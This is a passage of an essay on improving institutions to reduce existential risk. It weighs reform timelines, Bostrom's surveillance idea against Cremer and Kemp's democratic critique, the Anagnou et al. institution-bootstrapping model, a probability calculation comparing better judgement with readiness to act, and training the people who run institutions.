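Supporters of reform can also reply that nobody knows how much time is left. Suppose a reform takes eight years to have any effect, and there is a 40% chance that the main danger comes later than that. The reform is then worth 40% as much as it would be with unlimited time, which may still be a lot. Pandemics and nuclear war will also remain dangerous if AI develops more slowly than expected.

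Governments can move quickly after a shock. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, note that the United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. They mention it as a warning, because it gave the authorities drastic powers that outlived the emergency. Yang and Sandberg observe that institutions often form only after a disaster, which may be unacceptable for the worst risks. A near miss can create the same opportunity for reform without the disaster. People who expect to have little time might therefore do best to write careful proposals in advance, so that a frightened parliament can pass something better than a law drafted in six weeks.

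Another objection is that one person can rarely change an institution, which is why Friedman thought people should work on themselves. The usual reply is to multiply the small chance of success by the large benefit. Suppose 1,000 people campaign for ten years and raise the chance of a reform by 10 percentage points, and the reform would lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Each year of one person's work then lowers the risk by an average of one in 100 million. With eight billion people alive, that saves 80 lives on average, far more than most people save in a year. But if the campaign raises the chance of reform by only 0.1 percentage points, a year of work saves less than one life on average. Nobody knows which estimate is closer, and Cremer and Kemp warn that multiplying tiny, uncertain probabilities by huge stakes can create a false sense of certainty.

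A person's influence also depends on the size of the institution. Yang and Sandberg describe an experiment in which a committed minority of about 25% was enough to change a group's conventions. That share of an eight-person safety board is two people, whereas most campaigners could not win over a quarter of a country.

### More capable institutions and more power to harm

Better institutions could make matters worse by helping people build dangerous things faster. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, argues that deeper understanding gives people more power to do harm as well as good. He worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. He expects existing institutions to discover one eventually if science continues as it does now. If so, a reform that only made science more productive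 could lead to that discovery sooner.

An institution can be good at finding the truth and still produce something dangerous. The American government built the atomic bomb in a few years by pooling the knowledge of thousands of scientists and engineers and giving them clear goals. By most standards of collective truth-finding, this was a superb institution. Tools meant for protection can be dangerous too. Nielsen points out that brain implants might help people keep up with a hostile AI but also create new opportunities for misuse. An obedient AI could be disastrous in the hands of a doomsday cult.

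The best answer is to be selective about which reforms to pursue. Requiring laboratories to report accidents adds much less to their power than speeding up their funding does. Some tools are hard to sort, since a prediction market that can forecast which experiments are dangerous could also forecast which weapons will work. Institutions can also stop a technology. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to prolong the monsoon over enemy supply routes. Cremer and Kemp report that a 1976 treaty against the military use of such methods seems to have curtailed further research, though countries may have given them up easily if they expected little military benefit.

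Reform can also concentrate power. Nick Bostrom, an influential philosopher of existential risk, described a surveillance system for a world in which anyone could build a devastating weapon. Every citizen would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, and officials could send the police or a drone if they saw something suspicious. Cremer and Kemp reply that an aspiring dictator would find such a system very useful, and that powerful states, armies and technology companies create most of the danger. They cite a study of natural disasters in which governments that used more emergency powers had more deaths, even after adjusting for the severity of the disaster. Weak governments may rely on such powers more, so the study does not prove that the powers cause deaths. Still, a permanent worldwide dictatorship would itself be an existential catastrophe, so reformers have to consider the risk of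 causing one.

### Who chooses the reforms

Besides criticizing surveillance, Cremer and Kemp object to a small group of experts deciding which risks humanity should take. Most researchers in the field work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and billionaires provide much of their funding. Many of the most influential writers share an unusual vision of a good future, in which technology lets vast numbers of enhanced people live across the galaxy.

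This vision affects what counts as a risk. On Bostrom's original definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would never have reached its full potential. Many people would call such a future a success. An institution that tried to prevent existential risk on this definition might therefore push humanity towards dangerous technology that most people do not want.

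Cremer and Kemp propose studying the risk of extinction separately from the question of what future would be best. They also want panels of ordinary citizens to discuss proposed policies and approve or reject them. They argue that this would make judgements better as well as fairer, because in models a varied group can outperform a group of abler people who think alike. They add that citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended far-reaching measures, and that democracies prevent famines.

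Their argument is convincing about values, where expertise gives nobody a special right to decide. It is weaker about facts, because variety does not correct mistakes that most people share, such as scope neglect. A national assembly would also leave out foreigners and future generations, who may bear most of the risk. The organisers would have considerable influence too, because they would choose the question and the expert witnesses.

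Even so, a citizens' panel with the power to reject a policy is itself a new institution, so Cremer and Kemp are arguing about which reforms to pursue rather than for leaving institutions alone. Because they accept that most people can agree that extinction would be bad, laboratory inspections are much easier to defend against their criticism than a plan to steer civilisation over the next million years.

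### Joining before anyone else does

Whoever chooses the reforms, flawed institutions still have to adopt them. This is the bootstrapping problem. *Uncertainty, bias and the institution bootstrapping problem* (Anagnou, Salge and Lewis, 2025) uses the phrase for a narrower problem, in which people may be willing to join an institution once enough others belong to it but would lose by joining first.

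In their model, 20 people share a resource such as an irrigation system.

1. Free riders use the resource and pay nothing.
2. Contributors pay 1 towards it.
3. Monitors also pay 1, and each makes five checks on other people. In return, they divide a fifth of everyone's contributions among themselves.
4. A free rider loses 1 each time a monitor catches her. If there are m monitors, her expected loss is 5 × m/20, or m/4.
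5. People tend to copy whoever seems to be doing better.

Contributing costs 1. Free riding costs 0.5 when there are two monitors, so people have a reason to free ride, and 1.25 when there are five, so they have a reason to contribute. But somebody has to be the first monitor. She pays 1 to contribute and 0.5 to make her checks, and gets back only 0.24. Other people see how badly she is doing and do not copy her.

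The researchers then had each person misjudge the expected punishment by multiplying it by her own random factor, which was as likely to be above 1 as below it. With two monitors, for example, the true figure is 0.5. Someone who halves it expects a punishment of 0.25 and free rides, as she would have anyway. Someone who triples it expects 1.5 and contributes. When there are few monitors, overestimates therefore bring in new members, while underestimates change little. In the simulations, groups needed fewer founders as estimates became noisier, but they still needed some.

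The result depends on the kind of error. When people added or subtracted a random amount instead of multiplying, groups switched unpredictably between founding and abandoning the institution.

Anagnou and colleagues describe their noise as unbiased, but this is true only in a limited sense. If one person halves a figure and another doubles it, their average is 25% too high. The groups may have done better partly because they exaggerated the punishment on average, which the researchers separately found to help. In the model, members also only share out what they have paid in, so the finished institution leaves the group no richer than if nobody had contributed. The model therefore explains how a rule might begin to enforce itself, whether or not the rule is worth having.

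It would be rash to conclude that reformers should keep people misinformed, because no real people took part in the study. Anagnou and colleagues cite an experiment with real people in which making the size of punishments random reduced cooperation. They also note that people may need accurate information to resist a corrupt institution. The exaggerated fear of punishment that helps to found a good institution could also help to found a bad one.

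An honest rule can achieve much the same effect. The Montreal Protocol took effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the main chemicals, had ratified it, so no country had to fear being bound while most of its competitors were not. Such a condition works for treaties and pledges between companies, but it helps less with the broader bootstrapping problem, because a parliament that dislikes being checked will not create the check on any terms.

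### Two chances multiplied together

A simple calculation helps compare the remedies. Suppose the people responsible for a danger have a 0.6 chance of judging it correctly, and a correct judgement has a 0.2 chance of leading to the right action. Their chance of success is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. Raising the chance of a correct judgement by 0.1 gives 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. Raising the chance that a correct judgement leads to the right action by 0.1 gives 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, which is three times the gain.

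The ranking depends on where one starts:

| Chance of judging correctly | Chance that correct judgement leads to action | Success at the start | With 0.1 more on judgement | With 0.1 more on action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

When both improvements cost the same, it is better to raise the smaller chance. A safety board that understands the danger but gains from approving the experiment resembles the first row. A government that would act immediately but has misread the evidence resembles the last row.

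Cost can reverse the ranking. In the first row, improving action adds three times as much as an equal improvement in judgement, so it is the better choice as long as it costs less than three times as much. If a budget could raise judgement by 0.1 or action by only 0.03, it should go to judgement. Raising both chances by 0.1 gives 0.21, a gain of 0.09, which is slightly more than the sum of the two separate gains.

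The calculation so far leaves out the harm done when people act on wrong judgements. Suppose they also act on these with probability 0.2, and each wrong action does as much harm as a right one does good. The initial net benefit is then 0.12 − 0.08 = 0.04. Better judgement raises it to 0.14 − 0.06 = 0.08, but greater readiness to act raises it only to 0.18 − 0.12 = 0.06. Improving judgement helps more whenever a wrong action does more than two-thirds as much harm as a right one does good. This risk of harm matters much more if the action might be a worldwide surveillance system than if it is an extra inspection of a laboratory's filters.

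Training and institutional reform may each improve both the chance of sound judgement and the chance that a decision gets through. Rules for pooling evidence improve judgement, as they did in the forecasting tournament, and a trained official may be better at getting a decision through. The calculation shows which weakness to work on, but not the most efficient way to work on it.

### Training the people who run institutions

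One compromise between Hanson and Yudkowsky is to train the few people who design or run institutions. Suppose a course raises anyone's chance of judging a danger correctly by 0.1. The course adds 0.02 to the chance of success if it trains a board member whose correct judgement leads to action one time in five, but only one part in 100 million if it trains a citizen whose judgement changes the outcome one time in ten million. On these figures, training one board member helps as much as training two million citizens.

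The idea is also fairly practical. CFAR and American intelligence agencies have tried versions of it, and national risk analysts did better on a bias test after a short course. This approach avoids much of the cost and most of the delay of mass education.

But a trained board member may still lose a grant if she reports an accident. If the small community that Cremer and Kemp criticise also chose the trainees, it would gain even more influence over decisions that affect everyone. It would be safer to offer the training to whoever holds a particular post, including people who doubt that the danger is serious.

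Hertwig suggests a much broader way to combine individual and institutional remedies. He calls compulsory education, which uses a rule to build individual skill, perhaps the most successful systemic measure ever for improving people's abilities. But education would take decades to improve the leadership of institutions, because a child who starts school now will probably not run a safety board before the 2060s.

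A rationality course for people who already run institutions could spend less time on their private biases and more on the rules they control. A chair who learns to collect colleagues' written assessments before a meeting improves the judgement of people who never took the course. If the board then makes this a standing rule, the practice will still help after she leaves.
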